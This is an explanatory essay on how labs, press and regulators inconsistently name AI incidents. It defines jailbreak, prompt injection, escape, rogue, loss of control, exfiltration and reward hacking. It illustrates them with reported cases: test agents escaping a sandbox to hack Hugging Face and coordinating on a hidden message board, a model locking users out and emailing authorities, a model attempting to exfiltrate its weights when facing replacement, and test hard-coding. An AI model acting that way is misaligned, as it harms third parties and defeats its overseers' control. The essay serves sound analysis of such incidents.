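# Inconsistent Vocabulary for AI Incidents across Laboratories, the Press and Safety Institutes

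## What happens between an AI incident and the public record of it?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm; some definitions also include events that nearly caused harm. AI companies, journalists, the government institutes that test AI systems, editors of incident databases, and regulators all describe such events, but they do not share a vocabulary. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, still called "AI incidents" an "emerging term". A reader who sees "breach", "escape" or "security incident" often cannot tell from the term what happened, what caused it, or whether two accounts concern the same event.

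### Models, agents and tests

A model is the trained core of an AI system, a very large set of numbers that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. By itself it only produces text or images. An agent is a model that other software has connected to tools, such as a web browser or a computer's command line, so that it can take an action, read the result and choose the next one. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines agents as systems that accomplish tasks by interacting autonomously with the world. A chatbot's mistake is a bad answer on a screen, but an agent can also damage the systems it has access to. The paper mentions an agent with remote access to its user's machine that changed the system until the computer no longer worked.

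Developers run structured tests, called evaluations, on their models. Testing an agent means letting it act, so developers usually put it in a sandbox, a computing environment built to isolate it from other systems. Safeguards are the training and filters meant to stop a model from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) explained that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, remove some safeguards when they test hacking ability. Developers can learn little about how well a model could attack a system if it refuses to try.

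This practice makes test events hard to describe fairly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, after one of the company's own evaluations went wrong, it found that a model's propensity to compromise infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold under the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. A journalist who leaves out "with reduced safeguards" therefore misleads readers about the product they use, but a company that emphasizes the phrase can make a real break-in sound simulated.

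### Vulnerability, hazard, near miss, incident

A family has a large dog and a garden gate that opens onto a road. The gate's latch is so worn that a firm push opens it. The worn latch is a vulnerability, a weakness that someone or something could exploit, even if nothing ever happens. Letting the dog into the garden as children cycle home from school creates a hazard, because those circumstances could plausibly lead to harm. One afternoon the dog pushes through the gate and a cyclist swerves round it unhurt, which is a near miss. A week later the same thing happens, but the cyclist breaks a wrist, which makes it an incident.

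The same sequence can occur with an AI system. A sandbox has a software flaw (vulnerability). A developer runs a capable agent inside it, on a network that can reach other people's systems (hazard). The agent escapes and runs a command that would wipe a stranger's database, but the command fails (near miss). On the next run, the command succeeds and wipes the database.

People disagree most about how to classify near misses. Perset and Aranda file them under hazards, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection, counts "near harm" as an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also counts a near miss as an incident, and reserves "hazard" for the flaw in the system. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) notes that aviation uses "accident" for serious damage or casualties and "incident" for precursors and near misses.

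Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether to include events that harm nobody. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Nobody has yet shown that AI resembles medicine in this respect, but if it does, the choice of definition determines whether most recorded events count as incidents.

### From the log to the regulator

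In July 2026, OpenAI models under test reached the internet and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Every stage of the event left written records, so it serves as an example of who writes what.

Engineers and security staff write the first description of an incident for one another, often after software has written part of it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual layers of monitoring: filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs in real time, slower programs that recheck whatever the filters flag, and periodic searches of the stored logs. Humans still reported 38.3% of incidents in one study of generative AI cloud services that the paper cites.

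At this stage the purpose is repair, and the label in an internal log tells people which team should respond. An "outage" and a "security incident" may go to different teams. At OpenAI, one team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that there had been forbidden internet access. On 5 July, responders recovering a crashed server opened a security incident, rebuilt the server, and let the tests resume. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand what the messages between agents meant. OpenAI later conceded in its technical report that agents' behaviour does not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security categories. The label was not solely to blame, since the company also found fault with its procedures for passing on warnings, and its monitoring of models' written reasoning did not cover these tests. But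 a security ticket does lead the people who read it to focus on fixing the vulnerability rather than asking why an agent was looking for one.

Logs also contain far more events than anyone could write up for outsiders, so someone has to choose which ones to describe before deciding how to word the descriptions. In *Scoop*, a report for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.

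Both the readers and the writers change when a company makes a public statement. Executives, lawyers and press officers typically have a say in the text alongside the engineers. They have to inform the people affected and keep customers, and they know that a court may one day read what they write. OpenAI (2026) said its purpose was to help defenders understand what had happened. Its post of 21 July described a "security incident during model evaluation" and an "unprecedented cyber incident", and did not use the words "rogue" or "escape". The company marked its findings as preliminary and added to them a week later. By late August it was writing about misalignment, reward hacking (roughly, cheating for a better score) and a "warning shot". The company responsible does not always speak first. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said publicly that its models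 were behind it.

A newspaper then has about ten words to tell the story and attract a reader, and the reporter may not choose them. The page data for Chen (2026), *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, an article on the technology site Engadget, list someone other than Chen as "headline approver". Two headlines about the July event, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) and *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), from the German broadcaster DW, both attribute their description to OpenAI, but "went rogue" is not in the company's post. Putting "says" before an editor's wording makes it read as an admission. "Rogue" also suggests an agent that has abandoned its task, but Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) reported two weeks later that the models had been trying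 to complete their assigned tests.

Database editors work largely from these news stories, and they want entries that researchers can count and compare. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes how their methods differ. The AI Incident Database links public reports to incident records, the OECD's monitor clusters news articles, the AIAAIC repository relies on manual selection, and the MIT AI Incident Tracker relabels the AI Incident Database's records. Each needs a way to tell which stories concern the same event, often from little more than the journalists' wording. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) pooled records from three of these collections and used a language model to match them, instructing it to keep records apart when in doubt because losing an incident through a wrong match is worse than leaving a duplicate.

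Editors of incident databases that rely on news reports will mostly miss what the press doesn't cover. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, find that these databases over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow and diffuse harm. Ezell and colleagues point out that databases that depend on voluntary, public information also usually lack an agent's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works, which may be the best evidence of why it did what it did.

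Regulators have to work with words that legislators chose before the incident took place. A law that requires companies to report incidents contains a reporting trigger, a condition that an event must meet before the duty applies. An employee of the company concerned is normally the first to compare the event with the trigger, and a vague trigger gives that employee room to decide that the event does not qualify. Wei and Heim describe how American car makers responded when a safety agency had been unclear about which defect documents it wanted. The companies denied that defects existed, answered in confusing language, and denied that the problems had to do with safety. One of the companies later recalled cars for those same problems.

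Precise wording can also fail to cover an incident. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's law on reporting AI safety incidents did not cover the OpenAI event. The state's attorney general still sued the company, blaming a lack of safeguards, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). A lawsuit requires a responsible party, and unlike "rogue AI", the phrase "lack of safeguards" implies one.

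Little of what regulators learn is used to correct earlier accounts of an incident. Mengesha and colleagues note that European authorities have no mandate to publish or pool the reports they receive, and that the California and New York laws require no public disclosure. A company may therefore give its most exact account to an office that does not publish it, while the database entry is still based on the first week's headlines.

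### Three faults in the wording

Inconsistency takes several forms, and they call for different repairs.

Writers sometimes use one word for several kinds of event. Suppose a library's chatbot shows one reader another reader's loans, and later reveals the instructions its developer wrote for it. If both are reported as "leaks", a count of leaks will add them together, although the first violates someone's privacy and the second embarrasses a software firm. "Hallucination" has also long been used for different things. *Rigor in AI* (2025) lists uses that cover nonsense, factual error, and content absent from the input or from the training data. Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, found the same problem in that year's escape headlines, which covered events ranging from models exploiting their way out of a test environment to a controlled study.

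Ambiguity can benefit the writer. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) argues that AI developers and promoters use familiar concepts to gain confidence and legitimacy without taking on the commitments those concepts carry. The argument is persuasive about hype but harder to prove for incident reports, because a tired engineer with incomplete information would write about as vaguely as a press office that was being vague on purpose.

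The opposite problem is that people use several terms for one kind of event. If three shops bought the same ordering agent and it spent more than each owner allowed, one owner might report a "permissions error", another "unexpected behaviour", and the third an "unauthorised purchase". Anyone who searched for one of these phrases would find a single case and conclude that it was a fluke. Terms can also vary within one news story. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, counted 19 "actions". The article calls such events "incidents" and "unsanctioned actions", while its headline uses "hacking". The choice of term affects the count, since one incident may include many actions.

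Other words assert a cause or an intention that nobody has established. For example, a clinic's scheduling agent might delete forty appointments, and the local paper might report that it "sabotaged" the clinic. Someone later reads the log and finds that the agent had misread a date format. Calling the deletion a "glitch" on the day would have been equally unfounded, because that word asserts an innocent cause, and nobody had evidence for that either.

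*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends describing only what a system has proved able to do, such as saying that its output contains the answer, not that it "knows" the answer. This works well enough for chatbots but can lose information when applied to agents. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) described OpenAI's models as "colluding" through a "secret" message board, while OpenAI wrote of "unauthorized communication". The reasoning records that OpenAI published show agents dividing up work and remarking that an attack was arguably unauthorised, which gives "colluding" some support. The evidence for "secret" is weaker. The leaders of the July response did not know about the messages, but that does not show that the agents tried to hide them.

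A careful editor can often correct the first two faults from a good description of the event, by splitting the leaks or grouping the overspending agents. Claims about cause and intention are harder to correct because the evidence that would settle them is in logs and reasoning records that the developer holds. Sidhu and colleagues describe a classification scheme that partly addresses this problem by requiring whoever enters a technical cause to mark it as "known" or "potential".

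## What do "jailbreak", "escape" and "exfiltration" mean?

Security engineers used all three words before anyone applied them to AI models. A 1979 version of the Unix operating system introduced chroot, a command that confines a program to one part of a computer's files. By the 1990s people were calling the confined area a jail. "Jailbreak" may first have meant getting out of such a jail, which an engineer today would call an escape. In AI, a jailbreak now means changing what a model will do, while an escape changes what it can reach. Exfiltration concerns what leaves a system and where it goes.

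### Jailbreak

The word "jailbreak" became popular after Apple released the iPhone in 2007 and restricted the software that owners could run on it. Owners who removed the restriction said they had jailbroken the phone. American copyright law forbids people to circumvent some technical locks, so the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asked for an exemption. The Library of Congress granted it in a rule published in the Federal Register (2010), which gives "jailbreaking" as the colloquial name for the practice. EFF said the modifications "liberate" a handset to run applications its maker had not approved. In this sense, the person doing the jailbreaking owns the device, and the word has a sympathetic connotation.

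By early 2023 people were using "jailbreak" about chatbots. Willison (2026), a programmer whose blog has followed the subject since then, quotes a March 2023 article about OpenAI's efforts to stop ChatGPT from "letting users trick it into behaving badly (known as jailbreaking)". The comparison with phones is loose, because a phone's owner is changing their own property, whereas a chatbot's user is getting round somebody else's restriction, often one meant to protect third parties. The phone sense fits better when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, because anyone can then download and alter them. *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in the catalogue of attacks kept by the American non-profit MITRE, also covers this case, because its definition includes modifying the weights or the safety mechanisms.

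Developers usually use "jailbreak" more narrowly, for a user's input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) defines jailbreaks as "techniques that bypass a model's safeguards", treats "bypass" as a synonym, and sorts jailbreaks by how much they unblock. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a probably harmless request that the filters should have blocked as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a class of them.

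A company can truthfully report "no universal jailbreak" for a model that people have jailbroken many times. In a test that Anthropic reported in early 2025, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a model protected by prototype filters. Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if it produced detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. Willison objected that a technique that worked on only some of the questions would still have shown worrying gaps.

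Developers and outside experts can also disagree about whether a jailbreak has happened. In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Katie Moussouris, the head of a security firm, had read the report and rejected even this qualified description. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that Fable 5 had refused to review some code for security problems but had fixed the code when asked. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. "That is not a guardrail bypass," she wrote. Fortune (2026) repeated that line, and Techzine reported her as saying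 that no jailbreak had occurred. However, the first sentence of her article describes the report as being about "guardrail bypass techniques".

Anthropic and Moussouris largely agree about what the model did. Anthropic says it deliberately set its filters to block some routine defensive work, as a safety margin, and that the Amazon researchers got one such task past them. If a jailbreak is anything that gets past a safeguard, this was a minor one. Moussouris judges the event by what a coding model should do for people who defend software, and by that standard the model worked properly. A definition that Anthropic published in July doesn't settle whether this was a jailbreak, because it refers to "unusual ways of prompting an AI model", and asking a coding model to fix code is an ordinary request.

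It is probably better to use "jailbreak" for any defeat of a safeguard and to state the severity separately, because the word alone indicates very little about danger. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort an attack still requires, and how easily someone could obtain the technique. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new scores zero regardless of the other factors. The company's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, but one that led a model to find it today would score zero, because every scanner already detects it.

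### Prompt injection

Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command to the site's database. His main example was a translation program that adds the user's text to the developer's instruction to translate. If that text contains its own instruction, the model may follow it instead of translating it. According to Wikipedia, Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble had reported the weakness to OpenAI four months earlier as "command injection". In 2023 Kai Greshake and his team described the form that matters most for agents, in which the instruction is in material the model reads as it works, such as a web page or an email.

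Prompt injection and jailbreaks differ in who supplies the text and who is harmed. Suppose a letting agency uses an AI assistant to summarise tenants' emails. If a stranger emails an instruction to forward every tenant's phone number, and the assistant obeys, that is prompt injection. It harms the agency and its tenants, although they did nothing unusual. A tenant jailbreaks the same assistant by talking it into writing a threatening letter that its training should have made it refuse. The tenant gets what he wanted, and the harm falls on whoever opens the letter.

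*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections roughly by who the attacker is, since the adversary in a jailbreak is "typically the user". But users can inject prompts too. A user who gets a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor has attacked the shop's application, not the model's safety training. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, therefore defines a jailbreak by its goal and target, and an injection by its mechanism, which is untrusted text overriding a trusted instruction. An attack is not an injection under this definition if there is no trusted instruction to override. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* preserves much the same rule from Willison, who asked whether an application had combined trusted and untrusted text.

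Sorting incidents by mechanism is better because investigators often don't know who the attacker was or what they wanted. But it requires them to know what instructions the application had given the model. Some events meet both definitions, as would be the case if the stranger's email had made the assistant write the threatening letter.

People have confused "prompt injection" with "jailbreaking" for years. Willison (2024) complained that writers kept using the first term when they meant the second, and two months earlier he had faulted NIST, the US standards agency, for classing jailbreaking as a kind of injection. In Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*, a researcher explains why he misunderstood the difference when he wrote a paper on the subject, and credits an online discussion with changing his mind. Revealing an application's hidden instructions is still a common source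 of confusion. *SoK* counts it as injection, while Anthropic mentions it among other types of "jailbreaks", in quotation marks, and says it does not try to prevent it.

Jailbreaks and injections "can look similar" from the outside, as the vendor Pillar Security points out. A screenshot of a misbehaving chatbot shows the output but may not show where the instruction came from, which affects who has to fix the problem. The developer that trained the model and built its filters is mainly responsible for fixing a jailbreak. An injection also involves whoever built the application and decided what the model could read and what it could do afterwards.

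### Safeguards that nobody defeated

A model can have few restrictions without having been jailbroken. The simplest reason is that the developer left safeguards off. Anthropic says Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same underlying model, but it released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, with fewer, to a small number of partners for defensive security work. A partner who uses Mythos 5 to write an attack on a test system has not jailbroken it, whereas a member of the public who got the same result from Fable 5 would have. Evaluators who test a model with reduced safeguards are not jailbreaking it either. The output may be identical in each case, so an incident report has to state which safeguards were active.

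Outsiders can also use a model without permission. Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*, reported that members of a private online group had been using an earlier version of Mythos since its limited release that April. They got in through a contractor's system, partly by using the access of someone who worked for the contractor. Anthropic referred to "unauthorized access", which is the right term because the group got past a control on who could use the model. That control is separate from the safeguards on what the model would do for its users. Nothing in the account suggests that the model escaped or that anyone copied its weights.

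### Escape

A cloud company rents out parts of one physical computer to many customers. Each customer gets a virtual machine, a software imitation of a whole computer, and a program called a hypervisor keeps the virtual machines apart. Containers are a lighter way to isolate programs that share an operating system. If code inside one virtual machine gains control of the hypervisor, it may be able to reach every other customer's data.

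Security writers have long called breaking out of a virtual machine an escape. In May 2015 Fortune (2015) reported that an attacker could "burst out of certain virtual machines". It quoted the researcher who found the flaw as saying that it "lets you escape a container", although the flaw was in virtual machine software. That October, Dark Reading's *Xen Patches Worst Ever Virtual Machine Escape Vulnerability* (2015) described the basic assumption that code in one virtual machine "cannot escape its confines". Wilhelm (2021), a security researcher at Google, called one attack both a "full virtual machine escape" and a "guest-to-host breakout".

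In all these uses, a human attacker uses code to exploit a flaw in a barrier. TechTarget's *virtual machine escape* and MITRE's *TID-208* also define an escape as exploiting such a flaw. In some headlines, it is the attacker who escapes, as in Linux Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs*. Anthropic still used "escape" in this sense in July 2026, when it listed "virtual machine or container escapes" among the tasks Fable 5 should not help people with.

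In writing about AI agents, "escape" refers to something the model does. *Sandbox Escape*, an August 2026 glossary entry from the technology news site Forkast, defines the term as a model breaking out of an isolated environment to reach systems it was never supposed to reach. The entry contrasts this with jailbreaking, which it says affects what a model will "say". That description is too narrow for agents, because a jailbroken agent can also take harmful actions without leaving its sandbox.

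The phrase "the model escaped" can mislead readers about where the model is. *But have the weights left the server*, a July 2026 essay, and the discussion under it distinguish three computers, or at least three separate systems, in the usual arrangement. The inference server holds the weights and produces the model's text. The scaffold server keeps the agent running by passing text back and forth and turning it into actions. The execution server runs the agent's commands and contains the sandbox. When an agent escapes the sandbox, its commands start to affect machines outside it and can damage them, but the weights normally stay on the inference server.

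Writers use "escape" for at least three kinds of event. In the first, an agent crosses a barrier. The word is accurate for the OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face in July 2026, because they exploited a previously unknown flaw in software that stood between them and the internet.

In the second, someone has left a path open by mistake. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests, after a configuration failure left the test environment connected to the internet. Forkast includes this under "sandbox escape", but also explains that the models treated the real systems as part of the simulation "rather than deliberately escaping". An escape need not be deliberate, since an agent could cross a barrier by accident. The better reason to avoid the word is that there was no barrier between the models and the internet. The break-ins were serious, but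 engineers told of an "escape" would look for a flaw in a barrier when they should be asking why there wasn't one.

A badly configured barrier is harder to classify. The UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford built a benchmark of 18 escape scenarios, and leading models could reliably get out of containers with common configuration mistakes. We can reasonably call these escapes because the agent had to find and use a weakness, which it would not have to do if there were no barrier.

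In the third kind of event, an agent misuses access that its operator gave it. Willison quotes Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, which describes scenarios where the model had command-line access, was told to "take initiative", and encountered serious wrongdoing by its users. It often took drastic steps, such as locking users out of systems it could already use or sending mass emails to journalists and the police. This was not an escape, because the model crossed no technical barrier. A better term is "unsanctioned action", which means an action outside the scope the operator meant to allow, whether or not the agent crossed such a barrier. But the instruction to take initiative makes it debatable what the operator meant to allow.

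### Breakout, rogue and loss of control

"Breakout" means the same as "escape". Wilhelm used both for one attack, and Forkast switches between them. "Breakout" is more dramatic but adds no information. Alternating between the two may lead readers to think there were two events.

Calling a system "rogue" implies that it has stopped doing what the people responsible for it want. An escape alone doesn't show that. In the Oxford benchmark, the researchers set escape as the task, so a model that got out had done as they asked. "Rogue" would better describe the Claude Opus 4 that locked out its users, although it had not escaped from anything.

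People also use "rogue" for situations that differ widely in seriousness. *But have the weights left the server* states that OpenAI's AI "went rogue and escaped", referring to agents that broke rules to complete a test. A developer could deal with that by stopping the test. In a May 2026 article, *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Landymore quotes Jeffrey Ladish, the director of the research group Palisade, on a "rogue AI" that nobody would be able to shut down. One of the essay's readers mentions "rogue internal deployments", a term for copies of a model that run on the developer's own computers without its oversight. A writer who uses "rogue" should at least be able to name the instruction that the system disobeyed.

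"Loss of control" usually means that nobody can stop or correct a system any longer. *Linkpost for Jan Leike on Self-Exfiltration* reproduces a rule of thumb that Leike suggested in September 2023, when he was leading alignment research at OpenAI. Under this rule, a developer checks whether it controls a model by asking "is the model running on your servers". A developer can switch off its own computers. If the model is running on someone else's, the developer has to find the owner and persuade them to act, and copies may exist elsewhere by then.

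Under this rule OpenAI did not lose control of its models in July, because nobody has shown that the weights left its servers. But its responders restarted the tests on 5 July without understanding what the agents had been doing. They could have stopped the agents but did not know that they needed to. "Failure of oversight" describes that better than "loss of control", which should be kept for cases where nobody can stop the system any longer.

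Another reader of the essay pointed out a weakness in the rule, which is that an agent might be able to leave without its weights. If the surrounding software got out with stolen login details, it could keep sending requests to the model on the developer's own servers, and those requests might look like ordinary customer traffic. The developer could still stop this by shutting everything down, but that would also cut off its customers. The location of the weights is therefore good evidence about whether a developer can ever regain control, but weaker evidence about whether it has control now.

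### Exfiltration

Armies use "exfiltration" to mean getting people secretly out of enemy territory, and in computing it means getting data out. *Data exfiltration*, a Microsoft training text, defines it as "the unauthorized transfer of information from computers or devices". Anthropic's July 2026 list of prohibited uses adds a destination, referring to stolen data moving to devices "outside that owner's control". An agent that copies a confidential file from one of its operator's computers to another could therefore meet Microsoft's definition but not Anthropic's.

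*Data exfiltration* separates three things that can leave an AI system: the model, its training data, and the data that people exchange with it. Passwords and other credentials are a fourth. In one of the Anthropic test incidents, a model published a malicious software package, a real company's scanner installed it, and credentials left the company. Forkast accurately calls this "credential exfiltration". If a headline shortened it to "AI exfiltration", readers could easily think that the AI had got away.

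Stealing weights differs from stealing credentials because weights take up far more data. A password is a few characters long, while Willison noted in 2023 that a version of Meta's Llama model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, at two bytes per parameter. A developer can limit how much data leaves the servers that hold the weights, which makes copying a file of that size slow or conspicuous but would not prevent the theft of a password.

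Theft of weights by people needs no special term, since an employee or an intruder just copies the file. Some writers stretch "exfiltration" further. AlignTrust's *Model Exfiltration* also applies it to sending a model many questions and training an imitation on the answers. This may harm the developer's business, but no weights leave its servers, and the imitation is a different model that may behave differently. "Imitation" or "model extraction" would be clearer.

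"Self-exfiltration" is the newest of these terms. *Linkpost for Jan Leike on Self-Exfiltration* records an early use from September 2023, when Leike wrote that a model capable of it "would have the option to remove itself from your control". The model might leave against its developer's intentions, or a person inside or outside the company might instruct it to leave. "Self" therefore means that the model carries out the transfer, whether or not the idea was its own. Leike thought the result would probably be irreversible, since copies are easy to make and hard to find. He did not assume it would be catastrophic, because the model would probably fall behind newer ones and might do no more than commit crimes to pay for its computing.

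Developers then began using "exfiltrate" in reports on their own tests. In December 2024 Willison quoted OpenAI's report on its o1 model, which "attempted to exfiltrate its 'weights'" in 2% of cases where it found memos describing it as misaligned and due for replacement. OpenAI put "weights" in quotation marks because the test was staged and the files were stand-ins. Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 describes the model continuing to try to "exfiltrate itself from Anthropic's servers" once it believed it had made a viable start. Both passages are evidence about what the models would try to do under particular conditions. A news story that omits "attempted" or the staging describes an event that didn't happen.

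A model can also copy itself without exfiltrating itself. According to Landymore, Palisade found that models could copy themselves onto other machines without human help, which is self-replication. Self-exfiltration comes up in the same article only in Ladish's warning about what a rogue AI would soon be able to do. PromptRiskDB's *Agency (Self-Proliferation)* defines a third term, self-proliferation, which includes a model copying itself within the same data centre. By Leike's rule, such a copy is still under the developer's control if the developer knows it is there.

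The July incident started an argument about how closely escape and self-exfiltration are linked. *But have the weights left the server* argued that OpenAI should have to show that its models had not copied themselves elsewhere, and that the public should demand such proof after every sandbox escape. One reader called the request a non sequitur because nobody had reported a breach involving weights. Others replied that the weights would almost certainly be on a different machine from the sandbox, and that developers guard the weights much more carefully. The essay's author was not reassured, because the agents appeared to have gained full control of the machine they were working on and had moved through OpenAI's internal systems.

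The sceptics were right that an escape is only weak evidence that weights have been exfiltrated. But their confidence depended on how OpenAI had arranged its computers, which outsiders could not inspect, and one sceptic admitted he was guessing that the servers were separate. A company that reports an escape could prevent this argument by adding a sentence on whether it checked for copies of the weights, how it checked, and what it found.

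### Choosing a word from the facts

An editor can check whether each word fits an incident by asking a few factual questions. If the answers are not yet available, the editor can use "unauthorised access" or "unsanctioned action", which imply less about what happened.

| Word | Questions to ask | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Was there an active safeguard against this behaviour? Did a user's input get past it? | If the developer had turned the safeguard off, write "with reduced safeguards". If outsiders got hold of a restricted model, write "unauthorised access". |
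| Prompt injection | Did the model have a trusted instruction from a user or developer? Did untrusted text override it? | If the text defeated only the model's safety training, write "jailbreak". |
| Escape or breakout | Was there a working barrier? Did the agent's own commands get past it? | If someone had left a path open, say so. If the agent already had permission to use the system, write "unsanctioned action". |
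| Rogue | Which instruction did the system disobey? Who started the task, and was the system still pursuing it? | Describe the action and leave the word out. |
| Loss of control | Were the people responsible unable to stop the system? | If they could have stopped it but did not know they needed to, write "failure of oversight". |
| Exfiltration | What left? Did it go outside its owner's control, and without permission? | If someone only viewed the data, write "unauthorised access". |
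| Self-exfiltration | Did the model's weights reach a machine outside the developer's control? Did the model make the transfer, and did anyone tell it to? | If a person copied them, write "theft of weights". If the copy stayed inside, write "self-replication". If the transfer failed, write "attempted". |

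## Are reward hacking and specification gaming the same thing?

"Reward hacking" and "specification gaming" are terms from machine learning research that many writers treat as synonyms, but distinguishing them is useful. Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of a task without achieving what its author intended. Reward hacking, in its stricter sense, means scoring well on the reward signal used in training while doing badly at the intended goal. Both terms describe how a system got a good result, whereas "escape" and "exfiltration" describe what it got past or took.

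Both terms are closely tied to reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts a task many times and a program called a reward function scores each attempt. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, even when it isn't what the developer wanted, so a model that finds a way to score well without doing good work will learn to do that.

### Early uses of the terms

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei and colleagues, illustrated reward hacking with an imaginary cleaning robot. If the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, it may close its eyes. If it earns reward for cleaning, it may make messes to clean up. A designer who notices that cleaner offices use more bleach might reward the robot for using bleach, and it could pour the bleach down the drain. The paper used the term broadly enough to include a real example without reinforcement learning,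 in which an evolutionary search for a circuit that could keep time produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post for the AI company DeepMind, defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In its main example, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block over instead. The definition also covers people, such as a student who copies homework to get a good mark.

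Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that a researcher who only wants to know whether a learning algorithm can maximise a score will be pleased that it found the flipped block. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, surprised experts with a move that helped it beat a champion, and people admired the move. Krakovna and colleagues placed the Go move and the flipped block on one spectrum and conceded that they had no objective way to tell such solutions apart. Calling something "gaming" is therefore a claim about what the task's author wanted, which the author may never have written down.

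*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. The version in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, is titled *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, but its abstract still defines "reward hacking".

### The formal definition

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its expected return is the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards sometimes counting for less. Skalse and colleagues compare two reward functions. In practice one is the proxy, which the developer can measure, and the other is the true reward, which reflects what the developer wants. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of a policy π on the first reward function and J₂(π) for its return on the second. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies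 π and π′ such that:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two reward functions are hackable if some change of policy raises the return on one and lowers it on the other, and unhackable if no such change exists.

Suppose a user wants a program that converts dates between two calendars, and the proxy is how many of ten tests the program passes. An honest policy writes a real converter that fails on three awkward dates. A hard-coding policy finds the ten expected answers and writes a program that prints them and is useless for any other date.

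| Policy | Tests passed (J₁) | Worth to the user (J₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 7 | 7 |
| Hard-coding | 10 | 0 |

Switching from the honest policy to the hard-coding one raises J₁ from 7 to 10 and lowers J₂ from 7 to 0. Both inequalities hold, so the tests are hackable.

The result depends on which policies are available. If the developer hides the expected answers well enough, the agent can no longer hard-code them. Suppose the only policies left are the honest one and one that writes nothing, which scores 0 on both measures. Both measures now rank the two policies in the same order, so the pair of measures is unhackable. A more capable agent might find the hidden answers, which would make the same ten tests hackable again.

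Unhackable rewards are very rare. Imagine that the tests ignore readability, so that tidy code and messy code both pass 7 tests, but the user values the tidy code at 9 and the messy code at 7. With only these two options, the tests never rank the worse program higher. Now add a policy that writes tidy code nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time. On average it passes 6.3 tests and is worth 8.1 to the user. The messy code scores higher on the tests, but the user prefers the unreliable tidy coder, so the pair of reward functions is hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the set of policies includes every policy that chooses its actions at random, two reward functions are always hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

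Almost any realistic reward is therefore hackable, so an investigator learns very little about a particular incident from knowing that the reward was hackable. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and warn that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition is also symmetrical, so a policy that scored badly on the proxy but did a great deal of good would count as evidence of hackability too. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

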